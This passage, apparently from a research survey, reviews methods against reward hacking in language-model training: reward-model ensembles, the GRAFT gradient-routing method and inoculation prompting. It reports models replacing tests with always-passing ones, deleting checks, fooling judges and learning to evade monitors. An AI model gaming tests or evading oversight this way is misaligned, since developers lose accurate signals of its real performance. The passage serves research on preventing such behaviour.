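The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 2 looked roughly normal. The best string from a targeted search for high-scoring text scored only about 1.9 points above the average answer. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points at a KL of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out better ones.

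Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues, however, saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on quality, so that answers with large errors also tend to be bad. For example, an answer padded to five times its useful length gets an inflated score and is worse to read.

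A reward with a maximum, such as a judge's verdict of 0 or 1, rules out the catastrophic case but does not stop ordinary exploits. Zhou's policy, for example, learned to fool a judge that could only accept or reject. Limiting a reward can also distort the objective when very large values are genuine. If designers cap a trading program's reward for both profits and losses, the reward stays the same however far a profit or loss goes beyond the cap.

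### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also use several reward models and give a high reward only when all of them score an answer highly. If one model overrates a strange answer and the others do not, taking the lowest score removes the incentive to write it. Coste and colleagues (2023) reported that such ensembles help against over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded more cautiously that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

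Ensembles fail when their members share mistakes, as Zhou's three judges did. Zhou explains this by assuming that all judges respond to how plausible an answer looks.

Suppose that each of three judges accepts 90% of polished wrong answers and 10% of clumsy ones, and that half of the wrong answers are polished. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. All three accept the same wrong answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if their mistakes were independent, because they all tend to accept the polished ones. Training then favours polish, and once every wrong answer is polished, all three judges accept 73% of them.

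A majority vote would do worse, accepting 97% of polished wrong answers. Zhou proves that under any voting rule where an extra vote for an answer can never count against it, making wrong answers look more plausible cannot lower the share that the ensemble accepts. Adding judges helps catch empty answers and other glitches that fool only some judges. To catch plausible errors, the ensemble needs a member that judges by something other than plausibility, such as its own independent solution.

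### Confining what exploits teach

Some developers use a program or model, called a monitor, to look for exploits during training, and they subtract reward whenever it finds one. These penalties can teach a policy to use exploits that the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the reward unchanged and using the monitor to decide where in its network the policy stores what it learns.

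The GRAFT method freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to discard. Both sets are active while the model attempts the main tasks. If the monitor flags an answer, training changes only the set to discard, and does so twice as strongly. Otherwise, training changes both sets. The model usually also practises on separate tasks with only the set to keep active, so it learns to work without the other. When training ends, the developers remove the set to discard. The monitor never lowers the reward, so evading it earns the model no extra reward.

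In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equalled a target value, using each number once. It returned its solution together with the code that tests solutions, and earned the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the check on which numbers it had used, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the first of these.

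Without a countermeasure, the model replaced the test in most of its answers. With a penalty, it stopped replacing the test but deleted the check on the numbers in about 26% of answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers during training. After the researchers removed the second set of neurons, it cheated in 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% before training. On a version of the task that allowed no cheating, the share of problems it solved was roughly 16 percentage points higher than before. When the researchers trained both sets of neurons on every answer and then removed one, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers, so most of the benefit came from separating the flagged answers.

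It is less obvious why the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed did not spread, because training on an unflagged exploit does change the neurons that are kept. Ward and colleagues suggest that a policy already earning the full reward with one exploit has little to gain from trying another. On this account, the detected exploit crowds out the undetected ones, and the developers then remove it.

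The researchers also trained a model with 135 million parameters on six toy tasks. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed", and a penalty taught the model to use "indeed" consistently. GRAFT avoided such evasion in all six tasks, although here the researchers also penalised flagged answers during a small part of training.

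A third experiment trained a model with 32 billion parameters to imitate recorded programming sessions instead of training it with reward. Half the sessions contained exploits, and the monitor had labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30%. Without such a prompt, most methods gave low rates of cheating, and the experiment was too small to rank them.

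These results do not yet show that GRAFT would work when training a leading model. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and tasks that a model completes in one answer. The monitors were simple rules with simple blind spots, and the researchers chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail. GRAFT also fails when the policy starts cheating in every answer, because training then has no honest answers to reinforce. If the monitor overrates the same convincing errors as the grader, it may flag too few of them for the second set of neurons to absorb the habit of making them.

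### Prompts that permit the exploit

Inoculation prompting tries to confine an exploit to a particular instruction. During training, the prompt requests or permits the exploit, and developers remove that instruction before release. The model may then learn to cheat only when told that it can, rather than in general. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises an experiment from October 2025 in which a model imitated examples of cheating on tests. Because the training prompts asked for cheating, the model did not learn to cheat without being asked.

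The method can also work in reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the arithmetic task that Ward and colleagues used, added a sentence hinting at the loophole to the training prompts. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheated almost every time during training but almost never after the sentence was removed.

Ward and colleagues got weaker results on the same task, where the best of several such prompts reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The prompts did as well as GRAFT when only half of the problems allowed cheating. One explanation is that a model that cheats on every problem gets no practice at solving them, so it has little skill at solving them honestly once it no longer has permission to cheat.

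Giving a model permission to exploit its reward can limit the spread of bad behaviour without stopping the exploit. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment* reports that permission reduced the model's wider misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's November 2025 study, although the model still hacked its rewards more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic has since used such prompts in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to the review of the technique in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The review describes the protection in reinforcement learning as only partial. It also notes that after this kind of training, a sentence that resembles the permission can bring back the unwanted behaviour, even if the sentence means the opposite.
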